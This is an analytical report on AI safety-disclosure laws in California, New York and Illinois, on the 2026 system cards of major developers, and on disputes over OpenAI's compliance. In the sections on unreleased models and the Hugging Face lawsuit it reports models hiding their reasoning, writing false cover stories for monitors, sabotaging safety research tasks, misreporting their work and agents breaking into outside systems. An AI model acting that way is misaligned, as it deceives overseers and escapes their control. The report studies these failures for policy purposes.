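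### The White House accord and federal pre-emption

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor might well improve a company's safety reports, but the accord gives the public no legal way to obtain the auditor's findings.

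The accord is voluntary, so it does not displace the state laws. A federal statute could displace them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

Trump also tried to restrain state regulation in December 2025 with an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the states kept legislating. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. In September, state Sen. Jerry McNerney called Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety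 Risks*.

On 18 November, the Ninth Circuit was also still hearing xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training data. A federal law overriding all state AI rules would probably have ended that case. This is only indirect evidence about SB 53, because Congress could override safety laws and leave a training-data law alone. The state laws therefore appear to have survived until late November 2026, but the evidence does not show whether they survived to the end of December.

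The state laws also allow federal rules to replace some of the duties they impose. California and New York may each let a developer report critical safety incidents under an equivalent federal scheme, but their rules on public reports still apply. Illinois goes further and treats a developer that follows a designated federal standard as complying with the whole act, to the extent that it meets that standard. The federal standard must require comparable incident reporting and audits, but it doesn't have to require public reports. Read literally, this could let a company stop publishing the reports that Illinois law would otherwise require.

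### The rules side by side

The table gives the main provisions. "Redacted information" means the text that a developer withheld from the public version of a document.

| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline | Public content | Retention period | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Deploying a frontier model (over 10^26 operations); fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | At or before deployment | Framework; report with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Five years, for redacted information | None required; report states how far third parties took part | Up to $1 million per violation |
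| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | At or before deployment | Same, with a more detailed framework | Five years, for redacted information | None required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Same as California | At or before deployment; framework from 2028 | Same as California, with machine-readable summaries; audit summary and redacted audit report | Five years, for redacted information; deployment plus five years, for the audit report | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
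| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Seeking designation as a verification organisation; offering or conducting AI audits | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 (SB 813) | Criteria for designation; registry of auditors | Five years, for information redacted from a verification organisation's annual report | Voluntary for developers | Loss of designation (SB 813) |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Placing a covered model on the EU market (usually over 10^25 operations) | Before the model goes on the market | Summaries, only where needed to assess or mitigate risk | At least five years, for incident documentation | AI Office receives the full report; outside evaluators for most new models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
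| White House accord | Signature by the company | No enforceable deadline | No enforceable duty to publish | No enforceable duty | External auditor | None |

### One release under these rules

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. On 1 March 2027 it opens the model to paying subscribers in the United States and Europe, calling it a "preview". That morning it publishes an unredacted 120-page system card, in which the company reports that the model answered 62% of the questions in a virology test, above its early-warning threshold of 50%.

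On 10 May the developer replaces that passage with the statement that the model stayed below the company's critical threshold, which is also true. It adds no note about the change. In September it removes the card from its website while still selling the model.

Assuming the card contained everything else the laws required, the developer met its American deadlines on 1 March. Labelling the release a "preview" did not affect those deadlines. The first difficulties arise from the edit to the card.

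The state laws don't make clear whether the report must stay online. They require a developer to "publish" it on its website by the time it deploys the model, but set no end date for this duty. The company could argue that it complied on 1 March. An attorney general could reply that a report customers can no longer read is not "clearly and conspicuously" published, and that the legislature cannot have meant it to be available for only a day. The attorney general's reading fits the purpose of the laws better, but the company's fits the wording about timing fairly well.

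The retention rules apply only to information that a developer redacted. This card had no redactions, so the company could delete the published file and its own copies without breaking the five-year rule. The rules therefore require a developer that redacts one paragraph to keep more than a developer that publishes everything.

A developer can probably edit a published transparency report without announcing the change, within limits. No state law requires a changelog or notice for these edits, which is odd given that a material change to a safety framework needs a published justification within 30 days. The edited report must still summarise the risk assessments and their results, and it must not be materially misleading. Deleting results on bias would be lawful, since the law never required them.

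The virology edit is a closer case. The new sentence is accurate, and the company could call it a summary of the result. But a reader would naturally conclude that the test had raised no concern, when the model had exceeded the company's own early-warning level. An attorney general could argue that this is misleading. The company would answer that it had simplified a confusing passage in good faith, and the state might find that hard to disprove without internal emails.

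Members of the public would know that the card had changed only if one of them had saved it before 10 May and compared it with the later version. California's attorney general is in much the same position, because the developer never had to file a copy. New York's office would not have one either, unless it had used its power to require further reporting. Illinois requires a machine-readable summary, which would make the comparison easier for anyone who had saved both versions but would not preserve the first.

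The European AI Office might have the best record. The developer had to send it a full model report before the launch, and that report should include the virology result if the developer relied on that result to judge the risk. An official could compare the report with the public card, but the office has no obvious reason to monitor an American website for edits to the card. The public could not see the office's copy of the report.

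An Illinois auditor might discover the change in 2028. The auditor can ask for the materials needed to check compliance, which could include old versions of the card. But the act does not specify whether the first audit must cover 2027, and if the company has kept no earlier version, the auditor may have nothing to examine.

Employees are the most likely to know about a violation. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. METR notes that California's general whistleblower law protects other employees in the state who report one. The person who replaced the file on the website might therefore be legally protected when reporting the edit, but would first have to suspect that it was unlawful.

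## What developers published and left out in 2026

In 2026, the first year of California's reporting duty, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI each published a safety report for at least one major model. Some of these reports are much fuller than others, and Google often documented a new model by citing its tests of an older one. By November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about models their companies had not released, which no American law required the companies to report on publicly.

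### The main releases

The table gives one or two major releases for each of the five companies. Most of the dates are the developers' own.

| Developer | Model | Safety report | Evidence on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | System card | Card dated 3 September, the day of release |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | System card | Card dated February, the month of release |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Model card, 7 pages | Card out by 19 May, the month of release |
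| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Model card, 14 pages; safety and security report, 217 pages | Google last updated the model card on 13 October |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Safety & Preparedness Report | Not established |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | System card | Card dated 7 April; delay after release not established |

xAI changed the most. In July 2025 the public had only an adviser's word that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes methods and results for CBRN risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and also covers malicious use and loss of control. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found large gaps in xAI's testing. They noted that it had no data on how well its models can do AI research, and that no procedure linked a breached threshold to a decision about release.

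DeepSeek and Mistral both put model cards on Hugging Face. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that these cards ranged from sparse to fairly extensive. The Future of Life Institute reported that neither company had published a safety framework, and its reviewers gave both an F for risk assessment. A detailed report on dangerous capabilities therefore seems unlikely from either company, but these findings don't rule one out for a particular model.

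### Gemini 3.5 and its borrowed results

The complaint that Gemini 3.5 had no safety report comparable to Gemini 3 Pro's was fair in July 2026. Google had published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a stand-alone account of the model's tests under the company's safety framework, in November 2025. On 29 July 2026, that was still the only report listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* web page, which directs readers to the company's full evaluation results.

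But Gemini 3.5 did have a safety report of a kind. In May, the newsletter handyai, in *Model Drop*, criticised Google for releasing Gemini 3.5 Flash without a safety card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list with the date of each card's latest update, gives 19 May for this one. The newsletter may have gone out before the card did, or its author may have missed it. (The author also faulted Google for not giving ratings under the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's policy.)

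Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) has seven pages, including the cover. Google based most of its conclusion about dangerous capabilities on tests of another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, described three months earlier in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). It reasoned that 3.1 Pro was its most capable model and had not reached any critical capability level, and that 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new abilities in the relevant areas. Google ran extra tests on cybersecurity, where earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold. It concluded that 3.5 Flash stayed below the critical level but gave no scores.

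Google had also relied on an older model's results for Gemini 2.5, but this time it gave its reasoning in the first edition of the card, so readers can dispute it. Google also wrote that 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding". A cyberattack takes similar skills, so the missing cybersecurity scores are the ones an outsider would most want to see.

The card's other safety results are again percentage changes from an older model. For example, violations of safety policy in text fell by 3.9% compared with Gemini 3 Flash. Google says the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards because it has changed these evaluations, so readers can't add up the changes from one card to the next.

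Google's shorter cards also rely on earlier ones. To find full details of the acceptable uses of Gemini 3.7 Flash, a reader has to go from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* to its *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, then to the 3.5 Flash card, and then to the Gemini 3 Flash card. This saves repetition, but an edit to one old card can change the documentation of several newer models.

More has appeared since July. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in a card for its audio models, published on 26 August, that it had run its frontier safety tests on Gemini 3.7 Flash as well as 3.1 Pro, and that neither had reached a critical level. The long report on Gemini 4 Argon followed in the autumn. A full report would have suited Gemini 3.5 Pro better than 3.5 Flash, but Google had not released 3.5 Pro when The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* described it as "lost in training". Google's list still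 had no card for 3.5 Pro on 23 November.

Google probably kept to its own policy throughout. In 2025 it wrote that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family. Google describes Gemini 3.5 Flash as part of the Gemini 3 series, so by that classification the Gemini 3 Pro report had already covered the family. The policy is weak because Google decides which models belong to the same family.

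Google's list of model cards has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google explains in a footnote that it released the model "as an experimental model only", which suggests that it does not think experimental releases need cards.

### Long reports that are hard to check

Page counts are a weak measure of disclosure, although a 217-page report almost certainly contains more than a seven-page card. The seven-page count for Gemini 3.5 Flash leaves out what Google had published about closely related models, and a long system card may devote dozens of pages to capability benchmarks that help to sell the model.

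*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of eight safety documents including Meta's on Muse Spark, suggests a better test. An outsider should be able to trace a measured behaviour to the company's safety claim, then to its safeguards, and then to the risk that remains. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card fails at the first step for cyberattacks because it contains a claim without a measurement, a flaw that a much longer document could share.

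*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's card for those two models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed how transparent the documents were and whether outsiders could verify the claims in them. They did not test the models.

Outsiders often could not reproduce the published results. Several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results depended on internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Secrecy about how a company achieved a headline benchmark score is harder to defend than secrecy about test questions on pathogens. Simula found similar practices at the other companies, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors'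 and about test material that had leaked into its training data. However, Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about leaked test material that it had included in earlier cards.

Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 put worsening safety results under a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test and evaluate its own behaviour. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling self-harm. Simula's researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

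A law requiring developers to publish results would not have helped much here, since Anthropic did publish them. Readers have to look beyond the summary to find them, and most customers probably won't. But the researchers could make their criticism only because Anthropic had included the unfavourable figures.

### Decline or divergence

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known count of disclosures, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator on which a company disclosed enough. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 in 2023.

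These averages exaggerate the decline. The researchers revised the indicators substantially for 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they made several harder to satisfy. They also added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. In 2024 the researchers had begun asking companies to submit reports, which raised that year's average because companies used them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, so a company could score lower because it had not submitted a report.

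Some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues found that some companies no longer disclose information they used to. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The losses were also uneven. The researchers list six companies whose scores fell between 2024 and 2025: Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. Mistral and Meta account for 66 of the 93 points lost. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

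The index covers much more than safety reports. For example, 34 of its indicators concern inputs such as training data and computing power, so a company could lose many points while its safety reports stayed the same. The researchers found that companies tended to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks, though usually without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them.

The Future of Life Institute provides more recent evidence, collected up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six domains. Each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. The results are fairly comparable with those of the winter 2025 edition, because 35 of the 37 indicators are the same.

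| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | D | F |
| Mistral | D- | F | Not graded | F |

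The risk assessment grade is a better guide to safety reports than the "information sharing" grade, because it covers the tests that companies ran on their flagship models and the involvement of outsiders. The three leaders get only a C+ for risk assessment. Judging by their titles, none of the ten information sharing indicators covers whether a company published a safety report with its model. They include system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), incident reporting and lobbying on safety laws. Companies also get information sharing credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so this grade partly measures how far a company cooperates or agrees with the institute.

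Developers document agents much less thoroughly than the models they run on. The AI Agent Index examined 30 prominent agents using information available up to the end of 2025, including correspondence with developers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four had system cards of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no third-party test data for 23.

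The gaps were concentrated in safety. The researchers found no public information for 198 of the index's 1,350 entries, or about 15%, but for agents that operate a web browser, 64% of the safety entries were missing. Some of these agents run on models that have good system cards, but a model's card can't cover the tools, memory and permissions that another company adds later. These additions matter a great deal. In 2025, for example, a malicious web page could give the Deep Research agent instructions.

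Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% of them had what the researchers call safety-specific fields. But the researchers identified safety content mainly by searching for keywords, so a card with a standard warning that the model "may generate harmful content" can match as easily as one with test results. They found that many safety sections were standard warnings of this kind. Because the sample was based on popularity in January, it also includes many older models and none released later in 2026.

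They found almost no relationship between how often people downloaded a model and how many of these keywords its documentation contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen. Customers evidently don't reward thorough documentation enough for it to spread by itself.

By these counts, several companies disclosed less about how they build their models, and Meta and Mistral account for most of the measured decline. The gap between the most and least open developers is wide. The counts don't show that the leading American companies became less likely to publish a safety report for a major model, and xAI's card for Grok 4.20 is evidence against that.

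### Models that never reach the public

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but canceled the release at the end of September because the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards, Mother Jones reported. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps of a task it had carried out.

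Stopping the release was presumably the right decision if the tests went badly. But it also meant that OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report, because the state laws require one only when a developer deploys a model. Safety reports therefore mostly describe models that passed their developers' tests, although researchers could learn at least as much from the failures. The public knows what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra because Jain chose to explain it to a newspaper. A company can also still use a model internally after cancelling its public release.

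Two months later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. People at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and keep them for internal use.

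The sources are mostly anonymous, and outsiders can't check what they said about the tests. There is better evidence that powerful unreleased models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and Mills attributes the attack on Hugging Face to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

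If companies keep their best models to themselves, a reporting duty based on public release will cover fewer and fewer of the most capable models. Companies will still send California quarterly summaries on internal use, but the public can't read them.

A company can report on a model it has not released. Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Claude Mythos Preview before releasing it, and disclosed a large jump in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

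### A proposal for reports on internal use

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) set out what reports on internal use could contain. They point out that California's law and the European code require developers to describe internal use but specify little about what those descriptions must include.

Their proposal covers models that do "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure. It includes those that the public can also use, which is sensible because a public model can do more damage inside the company if it has access to the code that trains its successor.

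The researchers suggest 15 questions in four categories. Under capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones and how they score on tests of AI research. Under usage, it would describe the models' tasks and how long they work without human direction. Under safety mitigations, it would describe its safeguards, how hard it had tried to defeat them, and the results of tests for misaligned behaviour. Under governance, it would list prohibited uses and explain who has access and how it reviews its rules.

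They accept that this is a lot to ask, and would give priority to four items:

- the worrying behaviours the developer monitors for, and how it plans to respond
- the broad differences in capability between internal and public models
- the safeguards on internal models
- the share of changes to the training process for frontier models that a human expert reviews, and how

The last item is the most useful because the answer is a number that readers can follow over time, whereas a developer could answer the other three in general terms. If the share fell from 90% to 20% in a year, readers would understand what had happened.

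Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer separate periodic reports to a section in each system card because a company may change how it uses a model internally without releasing anything. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on internal deployment, but the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled, so there was no occasion for another. The researchers leave the definition of "significant" to later work, but one option they discuss is requiring an update whenever something undermines the company's published argument that its internal use is safe.

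Publishing this information could tell rivals that a new model is coming, and news of a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research could make them hurry. Details of a monitoring system could help people, or a misaligned model, evade it. The researchers would therefore have developers publish only summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They recognise that developers might examine their own practices less closely to avoid disclosing bad findings, the same incentive that could discourage them from testing their models. Confidential reviews would weaken that incentive, but the public would learn less.

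Another gap in the proposal is that it applies only once a model is doing privileged work, while the control problems that Mills describes arose in internal tests. A model could fail to stay contained before anyone had assigned it such work, and a developer that then shelved the model might never have to report the failure. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for such tests before making Mythos Preview widely available to its staff. Extending the proposal to cover the results of these tests would close much of this gap.

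Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but they think developers have weak incentives to mislead because a written record could embarrass a company if its claims later proved false. This seems optimistic, since the company is embarrassed only if someone discovers that the claims were false. Giving outside evaluators access is a stronger check and has some precedent. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for the first cross-company assessment of risks from internal deployment.

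## Alleged breaches in the first year of California's law, and proposed amendments

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed Anthropic's missing commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. It made a second accusation in September. OpenAI denies both. California's attorney general does not appear to have acted publicly on either, although he sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Both disputes depend on the wording of documents that OpenAI wrote. The governor has since proposed that California write the basic standards instead.

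### Safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards for models with this rating, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

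OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had said that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It admitted that the tests were only proxies, because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

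Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, points out that OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

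A regulator would first have to decide whether the framework required the safeguards for every model rated high in cybersecurity, or only for those that also had long-range autonomy. If a high cybersecurity rating was enough to require them, OpenAI's autonomy tests are irrelevant and the company probably broke its own rule.

On the second reading, the case could depend on whether the safeguards applied only once the model had demonstrated long-range autonomy, or whenever OpenAI could not rule it out. OpenAI argued that the model had not demonstrated it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule it out, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Three months later, OpenAI wrote that it had sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that it had. The same caution about autonomy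 in February would probably have triggered the safeguards.

The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. A sentence in a system card does not obviously meet SB 53's requirement to publish and justify a material change to a framework. OpenAI says it changed nothing and only explained what it had always meant. This explanation is convenient for OpenAI but could be true, and a regulator might need the company's drafts and internal messages to find out. Good faith might not be a sufficient defence, because the law's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements and does not clearly extend to the duty to follow the framework.

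### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its official safety framework under SB 53. It also kept the first, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when announcing the new document.

The new framework covers cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which OpenAI defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It sets out three tiers of capability for three of these risks. In the lowest tier for loss of control, a model can finish complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. In the middle tier, a model roughly matches human experts and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. In the top tier, it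 outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably show whether it is evading human control.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI assigned no tiers in its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity.

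That rating resembles the top cyber tier in the new framework, so readers can reasonably guess the missing rating. They cannot do the same for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI did not explain in either statement why the tiers are absent. The framework's wording gives each side some support.

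| Subject | What OpenAI wrote | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Use of tiers | It estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers" | OpenAI |
| Deciding whether a risk is acceptable | "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | Midas Project |
| Loss of control | It currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for this risk, as for cyber and CBRN risks | Midas Project |
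| Tiers for loss of control | Apart from those on AI self-improvement, they "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially" | OpenAI |
| Harmful manipulation | Its approach "remains exploratory", and it defines no separate tiers | OpenAI |
| Publication at launch | It publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" | Both |

Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to give each new model a tier in all four categories, which is more than the text says. OpenAI defined no tiers for harmful manipulation and did not expressly promise in the framework to publish a model's tier. OpenAI therefore has a reasonable defense if the complaint is only that the cards omit the tier numbers.

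The complaint about loss of control is stronger. OpenAI wrote without qualification that it estimates this risk and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. Readers should therefore find some account of the risk, whether or not it has a tier. OpenAI might point to material under other headings, such as the Astra card's sections on internal deployment and Apollo Research's tests. A regulator would have to decide whether that material counts as "details" of a loss-of-control assessment.

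The regulator would also need to know whether OpenAI had assigned tiers privately, which outsiders can't tell. If OpenAI rated Astra for loss of control but didn't publish the rating, it may have followed its framework and still published a weaker summary of its assessments than SB 53 requires. If it never rated the model, it would have to explain why using its own tiers was not "appropriate and practicable".

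There is some doubt about which document to check. OpenAI wrote that it records its results in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it equates with SB 53's transparency report, and that it also publishes details in system cards or elsewhere. If the report and the system card are separate documents, an omission from the card is weaker evidence of a breach. But SB 53 requires the company to publish the transparency report on its website, so OpenAI could answer much of the complaint by pointing to it.

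### The attorney general's lawsuit

In February the attorney general's office, the only body that can enforce SB 53, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Its silence about the Midas Project's allegations is therefore weak evidence that it rejected them.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has been much more active on the Hugging Face attack. He announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

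On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the claim. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the claim is based on misleading statements about safety and on agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

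Bonta may have had a better case under the older laws. The attack came from models in testing, and SB 53 does not require a developer to publish a transparency report until it deploys a model. He seeks penalties of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53, but he is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits.

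The lawsuit is partly about disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI reassured the public about its safeguards while failing "to comply with its own internal policies". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, but if both figures are right, the public knew about at most a third of them.

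OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address it (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also cited the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the dispute, but Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

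### Why vague promises are safer

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to" developers "to choose what the rules are". A developer's legal risk therefore depends partly on how it drafts its framework.

One developer might promise to publish a loss-of-control tier for every model on the day of release, and anyone with the system card could check that in a few minutes. Another might promise to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable". To show that it broke this promise, the attorney general would need internal evidence and would have to argue about what the words mean. Even if both developers tested their models in the same way, the first would have taken a much larger legal risk, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to adopt the second's wording.

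xAI provides an example of what precision can cost. In August 2025, according to Gallagher, it published a framework with a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, but nobody had to debate whether 71.9 was more than 50. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI did not have to defend that argument under it.

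Google's rule was looser. It had committed to new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6% on an abstract reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said that Google had run additional ones. The increase would be hard to call immaterial, but the wording leaves Google some room to dispute it.

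A developer can also keep its detailed promises out of the document the law requires. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary, and says it sets risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them.

OpenAI has had a similar arrangement since May. If the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose today, OpenAI could argue that the Preparedness Framework was no longer the document SB 53 required it to follow. The attorney general could reply that OpenAI wrote that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices". He could also rely on SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which also covers statements outside the official framework.

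A company can have honest reasons for loose wording. OpenAI says that monitoring a model after release may address harmful manipulation better than testing it beforehand. If so, fixed tiers could measure the wrong thing. Gallagher also cites the view of Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, that SB 53's lack of prescription is a strength because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards.

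Ball's argument is a good reason for legislators not to write the tests themselves, but a weaker defence of a promise too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has kept it. A developer can make a precise promise and openly revise it when the science changes. OpenAI has already promised to justify material updates to its new framework in a published changelog.

Outside auditors would be of limited help. Gallagher points out that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find no violation, because the framework is easy to satisfy. The same problem could limit the usefulness of the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

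### Why the Hugging Face attack may not have been reportable

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it was unclear whether this duty covered the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The attack caused limited financial loss and no physical injury.

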